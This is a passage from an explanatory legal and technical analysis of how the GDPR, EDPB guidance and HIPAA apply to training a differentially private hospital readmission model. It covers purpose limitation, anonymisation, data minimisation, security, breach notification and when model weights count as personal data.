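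Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), also a consultation draft, reuse for scientific research is presumed compatible, so the controller can skip the five-factor test. The research has to be genuine, and the EDPB gives six indicators: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, independent researchers, suitable objectives, and the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways. One of its examples of genuine research is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results. A retailer's private analysis of its online customers does not qualify. The hospital group's project may or may not qualify, depending on whether the group publishes and submits to review or only builds a tool.

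Genuine research is exempt only from the compatibility test. The group still needs a legal basis. The EDPB says the group can often keep the original one if that was a public task or a legitimate interest, but not always if it was consent or a legal obligation. The group also needs an Article 9 exception that suits the research. If it later wants to use the research records for a commercial product, the presumption of compatibility no longer applies and it must run the test.

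It would be risky for the group to train the model for care and think about the vendor afterwards if it already had a sale in mind. The EDPB tells regulators to expect some detail about the purpose at the development stage, including whether the developer intends to sell or distribute the model.

### Anonymising also needs a legal basis

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, treat turning personal data into anonymous data as processing. The GDPR therefore applies to producing anonymous model weights, even if it doesn't apply to the weights themselves. This processing needs a legal basis under Article 6 and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The controller can presume that the basis and exception for its earlier processing carry over, provided the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

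Older anonymisation methods remove identifying details from an existing dataset in a separate step. DP-SGD adds noise as the model learns from the records, so the permission that covers the training must also cover the anonymising. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the run. If the group trains the model to plan its own patients' care, its permission for care may extend to the whole run. If it trains the model as a product to sell, the presumption no longer applies, and the group must find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for that purpose. The exception is harder to find, since none covers producing anonymous goods for sale. Unless national law offers a route, the group may have to ask its EU patients for explicit consent or leave their records out of the vendor's model.

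One objection is that requiring a reason for anonymisation discourages a measure that reduces the risk to everyone in the records. The EDPB partly answers this by counting prompt anonymisation in the controller's favour when it relies on legitimate interests, at least if the controller also deletes the originals. That won't help the hospital group much, because it needs the originals to treat people, though it can delete the copy it made for training. One reason for the stricter view is that purpose limitation no longer applies after anonymisation, so patients have no say in how anyone uses the result. The EDPB therefore wants controllers to tell people clearly that their data will be used to produce something outside the GDPR's scope.

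### A model trained unlawfully and then made anonymous

Suppose a regulator finds that the group had no valid legal basis for training the model, after the vendor has already installed it in fifty clinics. Under Opinion 28/2024, the effect on the clinics' use of the model depends on whether it still contains personal data.

If it does, the vendor is a controller that processes personal data, and the earlier illegality can make its processing unlawful too. The EDPB expects the vendor to have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. If the vendor relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful origin is also a factor in the balancing test.

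If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The GDPR does apply when clinics enter new patients' data into the model, but the lawfulness of that processing is assessed separately from the training. These conclusions hold only if the model is actually anonymous, which a regulator has to assess case by case and can't accept on the developer's assertion alone.

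Regulators can still act against the group for the original training. They can impose a fine, which for breaches of the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also restrict the processing or order the group to erase the records it used unlawfully. If erasing only those records isn't possible, they may order it to erase the entire dataset, the model, or both, provided that is proportionate. The EDPB refers to all these powers when it discusses anonymous models, but it doesn't explain how an order to erase such a model would fit with its view that the GDPR no longer governs the model's use. A regulator could presumably act against the group's own copy as a remedy for the unlawful training, but the legal ground for acting against the fifty copies at the clinics is much less clear.

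A company could therefore take records it had no right to, train on them with a small epsilon, and sell weights that its customers may lawfully use. Stronger privacy protection makes the customers' legal position safer. Only penalties on the company deter this, and they must exceed what it can earn from the model to work. National law can go further. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules, although a court would have to decide whether anonymous weights are "data" under that provision.

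### What HIPAA permits

HIPAA allows a use of patient data if the Privacy Rule lists it as permitted or the patient agrees to it. It has no general compatibility test. Four routes are relevant to training a model.

| Route | What the US sites need | Limit on purpose | What differential privacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care operations | No permission from patients | Activities the Rule lists, such as quality improvement | Nothing |
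| Research | Authorisation, or a waiver from a review board | The approved study | Some evidence that the privacy risk is minimal |
| Authorisation | A signed form from each patient | The purpose stated on the form | Nothing |
| Creating de-identified information | A result that meets one of the two standards | None afterwards | Possible evidence for an expert |

Section 164.501 of the Rule defines health care operations to include quality assessment and improvement, and work across a patient population to improve health or lower costs. A model that helps a hospital reduce its own readmissions easily fits this definition. The definition also includes premium rating by health plans, so HIPAA allows an insurer to set prices using PHI it already holds, though generally not genetic information. But a hospital can't send its patients' records to an insurer for that purpose as part of operations,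 because the Rule allows disclosures for another organisation's operations only for a shorter list of activities, which doesn't include premium rating. HIPAA doesn't regulate an insurer's use of de-identified model weights to set prices.

Quality improvement becomes research when its main aim is generalisable knowledge. The same training run on the same records could be quality improvement or research, depending on whether the group mainly wants to fix its own discharge process or to publish a finding about readmission. For research without patients' authorisation, the usual route is a waiver from an institutional review board or a privacy board. The board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without PHI. It must also see plans to protect identifiers and destroy them early, and written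 assurances against reuse. A differential privacy guarantee supports the finding of minimal risk because it limits what the finished model might reveal about any one patient, but it doesn't replace the plans, which concern the raw records. Researchers can instead use a limited data set, which omits names and other direct identifiers, under an agreement that restricts its use.

An authorisation must describe the information, name or describe who may disclose and receive it, state the purpose and give an expiry date or event. The patient can revoke it. With a few exceptions, the group also needs an authorisation to sell PHI. If the weights still counted as PHI, selling them to the vendor could require a signature from every US patient whose records were used to train them. With tens of thousands of patients, that requirement would practically prohibit the sale.

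HIPAA departs most clearly from the EDPB's position in its treatment of de-identification. HHS explains that section 164.502(d) expressly permits a covered entity to use PHI to create information that isn't individually identifiable. The hospital needs no further justification, and its reason may be purely commercial. If the weights meet the Safe Harbor or Expert Determination standard, the group can argue that this permission covers the training itself. The argument is untested for models, and HHS wrote its guidance with datasets in mind. It would also fail if the weights turned out not to meet the standard, because the group would then have used PHI for a commercial product without any permission. In the pooled project, the group might therefore lawfully train a vendor's model on the US records, even though it must leave the EU records out.

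### What a vendor's contract must allow

So far the vendor has received only weights. Many vendors would rather have the records, so they can train a model themselves or adapt one at each hospital. As a business associate of the hospital, such a vendor may use the PHI only as its contract allows or as the law requires. Under section 164.504(e), the contract must set out the permitted uses and generally can't include any that would be unlawful for the hospital itself. The two exceptions are the vendor's own management and administration, and combining data from several covered entities to analyse their health care operations.

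Before a vendor trains on PHI, its contract should therefore specify whether it may train a model or only run one, and whether the model is for this hospital or for every customer. Training a model for the hospital's own quality improvement is a service to the hospital. A general product serves the vendor, and calling its development "management and administration" stretches the term. Most vendors that want a general product would rather de-identify the records first and train on the result, but they need permission for that too. Although the hospital may de-identify PHI itself, HHS states that a business associate may do so only to the extent that its agreement authorises it.

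If a vendor's contract with a hospital does not mention training, the vendor makes an impermissible use of PHI when it trains a model on the hospital's records, even if it uses DP-SGD with an epsilon of 0.1. The model might reveal nothing about anyone, but the training program still read the records for a purpose the hospital had not agreed to.

### The dispute over what models reveal about everyone

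The rules discussed so far protect the people in the training data. A model also affects people outside it, and whether that is a privacy problem is disputed.

In their 2014 textbook on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth imagine a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer learns of the finding and raises the premium of a participant it knows to be a smoker. Dwork and Roth argue that the study did not violate his privacy, because the finding and the higher premium would have been the same if he had not taken part. Differential privacy is not designed to protect him from the consequences of what the study finds.

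The EDPB makes nearly the same distinction when it decides what counts as personal data. In an example from its anonymisation draft, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and uses this pattern to rate a new applicant as a high risk. The EDPB considers the rating personal data about the applicant. But the rating doesn't prevent the old records from being anonymous, because it comes from a general pattern and the applicant was never in those records.

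Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, think this leaves a dangerous gap. They describe a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers use the recordings to train a model that predicts depression and anxiety from speech, carefully enough that its weights are anonymous. An insurer then acquires the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the GDPR applies once the insurer scores an identified caller, but reply that applicants have to consent if they want insurance, and that the insurer could hide the prediction inside a larger risk score without recording a diagnosis.

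They propose applying purpose limitation to the model itself. No one could train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which the training data was collected, whether or not the weights are personal data. Anyone who trains on anonymous data would have to trace its origin and show that the new model follows the original purpose. Developers of models with a high risk of harmful reuse would also have to register them with a regulator. Under these rules, the insurer could not use the voice model, and the volunteers would know that their recordings could not be used against other patients.

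Mühlhoff (2023) discusses the smoking example in an earlier article, *Predictive privacy*. He accepts that a study can establish a correlation between smoking and cancer in a population, but argues that treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a further step, a bet on a single case, which he calls crossing the prediction gap. He holds that predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will violates their privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment, even when the prediction is wrong. He also notes that if a small fraction of Facebook's two billion users state their sexual orientation, those several million examples are enough to train a model that guesses everyone else's.

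In the undated essay *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff uses this point to criticize differential privacy. He argues that a promise of strong anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive data, which is then used to make predictions about others. He suspects that industry promotes the technique for this reason. He offers no evidence about companies' motives, but the effect he describes is plausible whatever those motives are.

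Statisticians reply that the purpose of their work is to learn about populations. A guarantee that stopped anyone from drawing conclusions about smokers would also have prevented the discovery that smoking kills them. Any useful publication will also allow inferences about some people who are not in the data. Someone who knows that Alice is five centimetres shorter than the average woman in her country can work out her height from a published average, whether or not anyone measured her. Mühlhoff's definition also covers more than he seems to intend. It includes a hospital that flags a patient for an extra phone call without telling her that a model selected her, because the hospital has made a prediction without her knowledge and treated her differently as a result.

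This reply successfully defends the definition of differential privacy, but it doesn't show that insurers should be free to use the voice model. Dwork and Roth's argument is about whether the smoker's participation caused his loss, and a society may want to prevent the loss whatever caused it. The real disagreement is over where to intervene. Restricting models wouldn't help the smoker, because the finding fits in one sentence that any insurer can read. Only a rule about insurance pricing could help him. But nobody can write down what the voice model has learned, so an insurer can't make the prediction without the weights or the data to train its own model. Restricting the use of the voice model can therefore prevent the harm.

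Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule suits cases of the second kind, but its wording is stricter than the GDPR's rules for personal data. The GDPR allows compatible new purposes and favours research, while their definition would limit a model to the purposes for which the data was collected. Read literally, it could prevent the hospital group from using its readmission model to study why patients return. Adding the GDPR's compatibility test to the rule would lose little protection, because insurance pricing would still fail that test.

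No rule in force confines a model to its original purpose. The EU's AI Act only classes the pricing of life and health insurance as a high-risk use and attaches duties to it. If the hospital group wants its weights used only for follow-up care, it has to write that into the vendor's licence, along with a ban on resale except on the same terms. The licence binds only the companies that sign it, so it would not restrict anyone else who obtained a leaked copy, even though the copy would have the same epsilon.

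## How much data may be collected, kept and seen: minimisation and security

Even when the hospital group has a lawful purpose, both laws limit how much patient data the project may take in and who may see it, and the GDPR also limits how long the group may keep it. A small epsilon does little to satisfy these limits, because staff, contractors and thieves can reach the raw records without using the model.

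### The limits in each law

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. This rule, called data minimisation, covers the number of people, the number of fields and the level of detail. A readmission model may need a patient's age, but it hardly needs her date of birth. Because the data must be adequate, the rule also sets a minimum. If the group dropped everyone with a rare disease, the model might fail those patients. As Hoofnagle and colleagues point out, the Article 5 principles, including this one, still apply after someone has consented to the processing.

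Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), applies separately to each copy of the data. Laws on medical records usually require hospitals to keep treatment files for years, but they don't justify keeping the copy that engineers made to train a model.

HIPAA's counterpart to minimisation is the minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule. A covered entity must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum needed for a given use, disclosure or request. It must work out which staff need which categories of PHI, and it can't use an entire medical record without a specific justification. The standard does not apply to:

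- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one
- uses by the patient and disclosures to the patient
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses and disclosures that other laws or the HIPAA rules themselves require

Training a model with patients' signed authorisations fits one of these exceptions, but training it as part of health care operations or under a review board's waiver does not. A patient's authorisation therefore removes HIPAA's limit on how much data may be used, while consent under the GDPR does not remove the equivalent limit. HIPAA also has no general storage limit, although a business associate must return or destroy PHI when its contract ends, if feasible.

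HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and they take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that covered entities then have 180 days to comply. HHS had proposed a new exception to the minimum necessary standard. According to an April summary by NCVHS (2026), its advisory committee on health data, the exception would cover disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual's care, but not for population-based work. An exception in those terms wouldn't help the hospital group, because a readmission model is population-based and the group can train it without sending anything to a health plan.

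### Which form protects against whom

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) identify six points at which an adversary could get at the data in *SoK*, their survey of minimisation techniques in machine learning. Two are in training, when the collector gathers the records and after it has prepared them. Two are the equivalent points in prediction, when the model receives a new person's data. The other two are the collector's storage and the finished model. Their running example is a hospital that gathers patient data and pays a cloud provider to train a model that predicts disease.

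Central differential privacy protects the training data only against someone who has the model. The hospital still collects every record in the clear, and in this example the cloud provider receives them too. Staab and colleagues conclude that differential privacy only partly fulfils the regulatory requirements because it reduces the personal information in a model at such a late stage. A project's epsilon would be just as valid if the project used a million complete medical files where 100,000 short extracts would do, kept them for decades and showed them to every employee.

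| Arrangement | Against the collector | Against a thief of stored data | Against someone who has the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central differential privacy | No | No | Yes |
| Local differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federated learning alone | Partly | Partly | No |
| Training on encrypted data | Yes | Yes | No |

In the distributed form, each participant adds a small share of the noise, and cryptography ensures that the server can read only the combined result. This avoids most of the local form's loss of accuracy but needs extra infrastructure. Federated learning keeps records where they are and sends only model updates to a central server. Staab and colleagues warn that a server that inspects those updates can extract full training examples from them, so developers often add secure computation and differential privacy. Unlike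 central differential privacy, training on encrypted data hides the records from everyone during training but does not protect the finished model, which under ideal conditions is the same as one trained on the originals and can leak just as much.

The distributed form could suit the hospital group if each site acted as one participant. Each site would still hold its own patients' raw records, which it needs for treatment, but no central team would need a pooled copy. That would remove the most attractive target for a thief, and fewer staff would have access to the records.

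None of this covers a new patient whose chart a nurse enters into the finished model. The group can apply local differential privacy at that point, but Staab and colleagues note that this limits how useful the predictions can be. A risk score calculated from a randomly altered chart would be a poor basis for her care. The group has to minimise her data in other ways, mainly by asking for fewer fields.

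### Why noise rewards larger datasets

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who return within 30 days. Each patient counts as 1 or 0, and the share is the mean of n such values. If n is public, changing one patient's value moves the mean by at most 1/n. The Laplace mechanism divides this sensitivity by epsilon, so

noise scale = 1 / (n × ε)

This epsilon compares two possible values for one person, as in the depression survey. With 1,000 patients and an epsilon of 0.5, the scale is 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, it is 0.02 points. The hospital could instead strengthen the guarantee by lowering epsilon to 0.05, which would keep the scale at 0.2 points with 10,000 patients.

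Adding attributes has the opposite effect. If the hospital also wants the shares of patients who smoke, have diabetes and so on, it must divide the same budget among d statistics, so each gets ε/d and the noise scale becomes d/(n × ε). For 50 attributes and 1,000 patients, the scale is 10 percentage points, which makes a true share of 15% unrecognisable. The hospital would need 50,000 patients to get back to 0.2 points. With Gaussian noise, the noise on each statistic grows only with the square root of d for a given guarantee, or about sevenfold for 50 attributes.

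The pressure this creates to collect more data depends on the other errors in the figure. If the hospital treats its patients as a sample of future ones, a share of 15% among 1,000 patients has a sampling error of about 1.1 percentage points even without added noise. For a single statistic at an epsilon of 0.5, the Laplace noise exceeds the sampling error only below about 63 patients. If the same budget has to cover 50 statistics, the noise exceeds the sampling error below about 157,000 patients. A hospital that asks few questions therefore has little reason to collect data on more people to offset the noise.

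The penalty on attributes is also limited to those a hospital publishes statistics about. A hospital can store 500 more fields about every patient without using any privacy budget, as long as it never computes anything from them. Data minimisation would still forbid the hospital from collecting them without a need.

### The same incentives in DP-SGD

More records also reduce the effect of the noise in model training. In the earlier example of DP-SGD, each of a million records had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a batch. With ten million records and the same sampling rate, a batch would hold about 10,000 records instead of 1,000. The program would add the same noise to the sum of the gradients and reach the same epsilon, but the noise in the average would be a tenth as large. The model's errors need not fall tenfold, because noise is only one cause of them. Still, Staab and colleagues treat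 it as well established that differentially private training needs more data to reach a given accuracy. They describe this as a trade-off, because a group that adds records to offset the noise still protects people from anyone who obtains the model, but exposes more people if someone obtains the records.

Private training penalises extra fields only weakly. An extra field doesn't change epsilon, because the program clips each gradient to the same length regardless of the number of fields. But the program adds noise to every parameter, and extra fields usually bring extra parameters. In a logistic regression with one parameter per field, going from 50 fields to 100 makes the whole noise vector about 41% longer, while the clipping limit on the signal stays the same. In a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the same change lengthens it by about 8%, because most of the parameters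 lie deeper in the network. A field that predicts readmission well can easily make up for the added noise. Staab and colleagues accordingly say that private training benefits from removing *irrelevant* features. The legal requirement is much stricter, because even an informative field can be more than the purpose needs.

A guarantee per admission also gives the hospital group a technical reason to keep data for longer, against the aim of storage limitation. Because the group counts admissions, training on ten years of them instead of two would give it about five times as many records without adding many patients, and it could expect a more accurate model. But someone admitted once a year would go from two records to ten, too many for the guarantee to convert into a meaningful one per patient. If the unit were the patient, old admissions might still improve the model, but they wouldn't reduce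 the noise, because the program clips each patient's total contribution.

### Research on minimisation

Engineers can take in fewer records or less detail about each person, which Staab and colleagues call horizontal and vertical minimisation. Leaving out half the patients protects that half completely but does nothing for the other half. It can even increase the risk to the remaining patients, because a training program that takes the same number of steps on a smaller dataset uses each record more often, which increases memorisation. In DP-SGD, the sampling rate rises, which increases epsilon unless the program adds more noise.

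Vertical minimisation reduces what an intruder would learn about each person. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) was an early attempt to automate it for the data a model needs when making predictions. The method looks for coarser values, such as an age range instead of an exact age, that keep predictions accurate enough. An extension gives people some say in which data they provide. But as Staab and colleagues note, a developer needs detailed records to work out which details are unnecessary, so the method mostly benefits people whose data is collected later.

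Fewer fields don't always mean more privacy. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) turned the legal definitions into an optimisation problem, tested several algorithms for solving it, and found a mismatch between the privacy people expect from minimisation and the privacy it delivers. Correlation between fields is one likely reason. If the hospital group deletes the diagnosis but keeps the list of prescriptions, anyone who sees insulin on the list can guess diabetes. Staab and colleagues therefore call a count of sensitive fields a naive measure of risk, and describe testing whether someone could reconstruct the missing values or link the records to other sources. Minimisation can't replace differential privacy either, because a model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset may still have memorised it.

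### Evidence that the data is necessary

"Limited to what is necessary" is hard to turn into a number. Staab and colleagues mention the case in which much more data makes a model slightly more accurate, and they find no standard way to weigh the extra data against the gain in accuracy. A hospital can still produce useful evidence by deciding beforehand how good the model has to be, preferably in clinical terms, such as how many readmissions it should predict among the 1,000 patients it ranks as most at risk.

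The group could then train on random subsets of its patients, with the same privacy guarantee each time, and record the accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model correctly predicts 290 readmissions with 50,000 patients, 330 with 100,000 and 335 with all 200,000, and the clinicians had asked for at least 320. The model meets that target with 100,000 patients, and doubling the number adds only five correct predictions, so the group would struggle to call the additional patients' data necessary. It should repeat each run, because random noise in DP-SGD could easily produce a difference of five. It should also check the results for smaller groups of patients, because accuracy for them may depend on the larger dataset even when average accuracy doesn't.

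Testing which fields the model needs takes more care. If the group removes the prescriptions, the diagnoses may make up for them, and vice versa. Testing one field at a time would then make both look unnecessary, although the model needs at least one of them. The group can avoid this problem by starting from a short list and adding fields until the model is good enough. It should also test coarser values, such as an age band instead of the birth date or a region instead of the postcode.

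Like other trial models, these tests can use up privacy budget, and all of them process patient data. A pilot on synthetic records would use less of both, though a generator trained on real patients' records without differential privacy may memorise some of them. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything, define precise collection criteria, and filter out categories they don't need. The recommendations exclude an organisation's own records, but a hospital could sensibly follow the same steps in the same order.

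A harder legal question arises if the model would reach the target with 40,000 patients without differential privacy but needs 100,000 with it, because the other 60,000 are in the dataset only to offset the noise. One can argue that the purpose is an accurate model that doesn't expose anyone, and that this requires all 100,000 patients. The argument is fairly strong when the weights are going to a vendor, because the group can't control who queries them afterwards. It is weak when the model stays on the hospital's own servers, where access controls could provide much of the same protection without adding 60,000 records to the training copy.

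### Keeping and guarding the raw records

Differential privacy can support a short retention period. Once the group has released a model or a set of statistics, people can use it indefinitely without the records, so continued use is no reason to keep the training copy. Yearly retraining is a weak reason too, because engineers can make a new extract from the treatment files each time. The group does need to keep the settings of each run, but these need not contain patient data.

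Access should depend on a person's role. Clinicians need the full records of the patients they treat. An engineer who tunes the model rarely needs to read anyone's record, so the group can have her submit code to a locked system that returns only differentially private results. She then learns no more about a patient than the guarantee allows an outsider to learn. Central differential privacy restricts what staff see in this setup only because access controls prevent them from bypassing it. The group should protect logs in the same way and treat saved gradients of individual records as patient data, because an attacker can reconstruct training examples from model updates.

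Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures. A controller that hires others to process data must pass these duties on to them. Hoofnagle and colleagues report that service providers now make contractual commitments on security, breach notification and retention. A cloud provider that trains the hospital group's model would have to make the same commitments.

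The HIPAA Security Rule divides its detailed specifications for protecting electronic PHI into "required" and "addressable" ones. Encryption is addressable, so a hospital may decide not to encrypt if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable in its situation and adopts an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

In January 2025 HHS proposed to end this distinction and to require an inventory of technology assets (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*). The proposal would also require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that the text doesn't name those standards. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments (Fierce Healthcare, *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). It had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the government's regulatory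 agenda now lists it as a long-term action projected for July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates aren't fixed. The existing Security Rule therefore still applies, and the Privacy Rule amendments that take effect in January 2027 are a separate measure.

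### When records leak

A model's epsilon has no effect on the duty to report a breach of its training data. Suppose someone steals an engineer's laptop that holds the unencrypted training extract, with all 200,000 patients. Under the GDPR, the group must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the theft, unless the theft is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high, as it surely is here. Under HIPAA, the group must notify the affected US patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Because the theft affects more than 500 people, it must notify HHS at the same time, and probably the local media.

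Encryption does affect the duty to notify. HIPAA requires notification only for "unsecured" PHI, so it would not require the group to notify anyone if the laptop had been encrypted to HHS's standard and the thief did not have the key. Under the GDPR, encryption can remove the duty to tell patients, and may lower the risk enough that the group need not notify the authority. A hospital therefore has a good reason to encrypt its training data even while the Security Rule leaves it a choice.

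The GDPR defines a breach broadly, including the accidental loss or destruction of data. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected this definition to produce many more notices, and cited a fourfold rise in reports to the UK regulator in the months after the GDPR became enforceable.

If the thief took only the model's weights, and the weights still counted as personal data or PHI, the group would have to assess how likely anyone was to learn something about a patient from them. A strong differential privacy guarantee for each patient would support a finding of low risk. The group's epsilon of 2 per admission would give much weaker support, particularly for patients with many admissions.

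### Data protection by design

The best argument for counting differential privacy towards compliance with these principles is Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their processing from the planning stage, through measures that put principles such as minimisation into effect. Staab and colleagues define minimisation in machine learning as any change that reduces the information available to at least one adversary. DP-SGD meets this definition because anyone who receives the model's weights can learn less about each patient than they could from a model trained without it.

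The text of Article 25 gives this reading some support. By default, a controller may process only the data each purpose requires, and this duty covers how much data it collects, how long it stores the data and how accessible the data is. The controller must prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some step to allow it. A model trained without differential privacy that has memorised patients' records can make them accessible in this way once a vendor distributes it. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after distribution, when the vendor's passwords and staff rules no longer control access to the weights.

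Article 25 doesn't make differential privacy compulsory, since it lets controllers consider cost, the state of the art and the severity of the risks. For a model that twenty nurses use on a hospital server, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the added protection. The group would need a good reason to leave differential privacy out of a model whose weights it plans to sell. It would also have to defend the details of its design, because Article 25 calls for effective measures. A regulator could fairly ask why the group protected each admission separately when it could have protected all of a patient's admissions together.

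## When a trained model is anonymous under the GDPR

The GDPR covers the weights of the hospital group's trained model only if they are personal data. A differential privacy guarantee can be important evidence that they are not, but the GDPR does not set a value of epsilon at which weights count as anonymous.

### The test in Recital 26

The GDPR's articles define personal data but not anonymous data. Recital 26 describes anonymous information. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling them out. The cost and time required, the available technology and technological developments all affect whether a means is reasonably likely to be used.

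Information is personal data only if it relates to a person. The EDPB explains in its draft anonymisation guidelines that this link can come from content, purpose or effect. A medical record is about the patient. The value of a house relates to its owner when a tax office uses it to calculate her tax. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks.

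Aggregate data can also relate to an individual if some technique can extract a fact about that individual from it. Most of a readmission model's weights may encode only general patterns, such as a higher risk after heart failure. But if the training data contained just one 34-year-old with a certain rare disease, and the model gives anyone of that description a 99% risk because she was readmitted, the weights hold information about her.

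The patient is identifiable if somebody can distinguish her from other people and so treat her differently, even without knowing her name. In one of the EDPB's examples, many people in a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person does both, which is enough to identify that person. Anyone who knows the patient's age and diagnosis can pick her out in the same way.

The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. Under EU case law, it is insignificant where identification is illegal, practically impossible, or would take disproportionate time, money or labour. The EDPB applies these exceptions cautiously. If a company can't run an attack itself but could easily hire someone who can, the attack counts as a means it is likely to use. A company's lack of motive is weak evidence that it won't identify anyone, because motives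 change and people sometimes identify others by accident. A legal ban normally counts, but not where there is good evidence that the people it binds ignore it.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

Recital 26 refers to "another person" without explaining whose ability to identify people matters. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European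 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, argued that coded data remains personal as long as the identifying information exists somewhere.

The Court rejected that rule. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but they might not be for Deloitte, provided it couldn't undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out these conditions and reports that the case went back to the lower court. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definitions in the same way as the GDPR's.

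Under the ruling, if a holder passes data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder too. The Court also held that the SRB should have told participants about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The hospital group would therefore be wise to name the vendor in its privacy notices even if it expects the weights to be anonymous.

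Unlike the coded comments, differentially private weights have no key. The group still holds its patients' records, but it can't use them to decode the weights as the SRB could decode the comments. The definition of differential privacy allows for an attacker who knows every record except the target's. A strong guarantee for each patient could therefore support a claim that the weights are anonymous even in the group's own hands, a claim the group could not make about coded records while it kept the key.

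The vendor's own abilities matter only if it decides for itself how and why to use the weights. If it merely hosts the model on the group's behalf, the EDPB would judge the weights from the group's perspective, so they would be personal data for the vendor whenever they were for the group.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write part of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for a holder who couldn't identify anyone from it, and it would not become personal for that holder merely because a later recipient could. This second rule conflicts with the Court's rule about passing data on. A vendor could therefore treat the weights as anonymous while selling them to buyers who could identify patients, although the buyers would still have to comply with the GDPR.

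The member states' position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported. The GDPR amendments were still planned on 17 November, when the German news site netzpolitik.org covered them on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. For now, the hospital group has to apply the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

### The EDPB's test for AI models

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people in its training data. One example is a generative model fine-tuned on someone's voice to imitate them.

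Other models, including one that predicts readmission, need individual assessment. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, even if the extracted data is only probably right
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

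An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, as well as unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. Encoding information as weights does not make it anonymous, because software may be able to recover it.

The opinion gives differential privacy as an example of a privacy-preserving technique. The EDPB tells regulators to check whether the controller has used such techniques and whether they are appropriate and effective. It does not specify an acceptable epsilon, delta or unit of privacy. It also states that using or omitting any measure on its list is not conclusive, so a model can be anonymous without differential privacy, and using it does not guarantee anonymity.

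The other measures on the list include removing unnecessary personal data before training, using regularisation to reduce overfitting to individual records, and testing the model against attacks. A failed attack is evidence only that the model resists that particular attack. The controller also has to document what it did, and a regulator that can't confirm the anonymity claim may find a breach of the accountability principle.

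### Weights compared with query access

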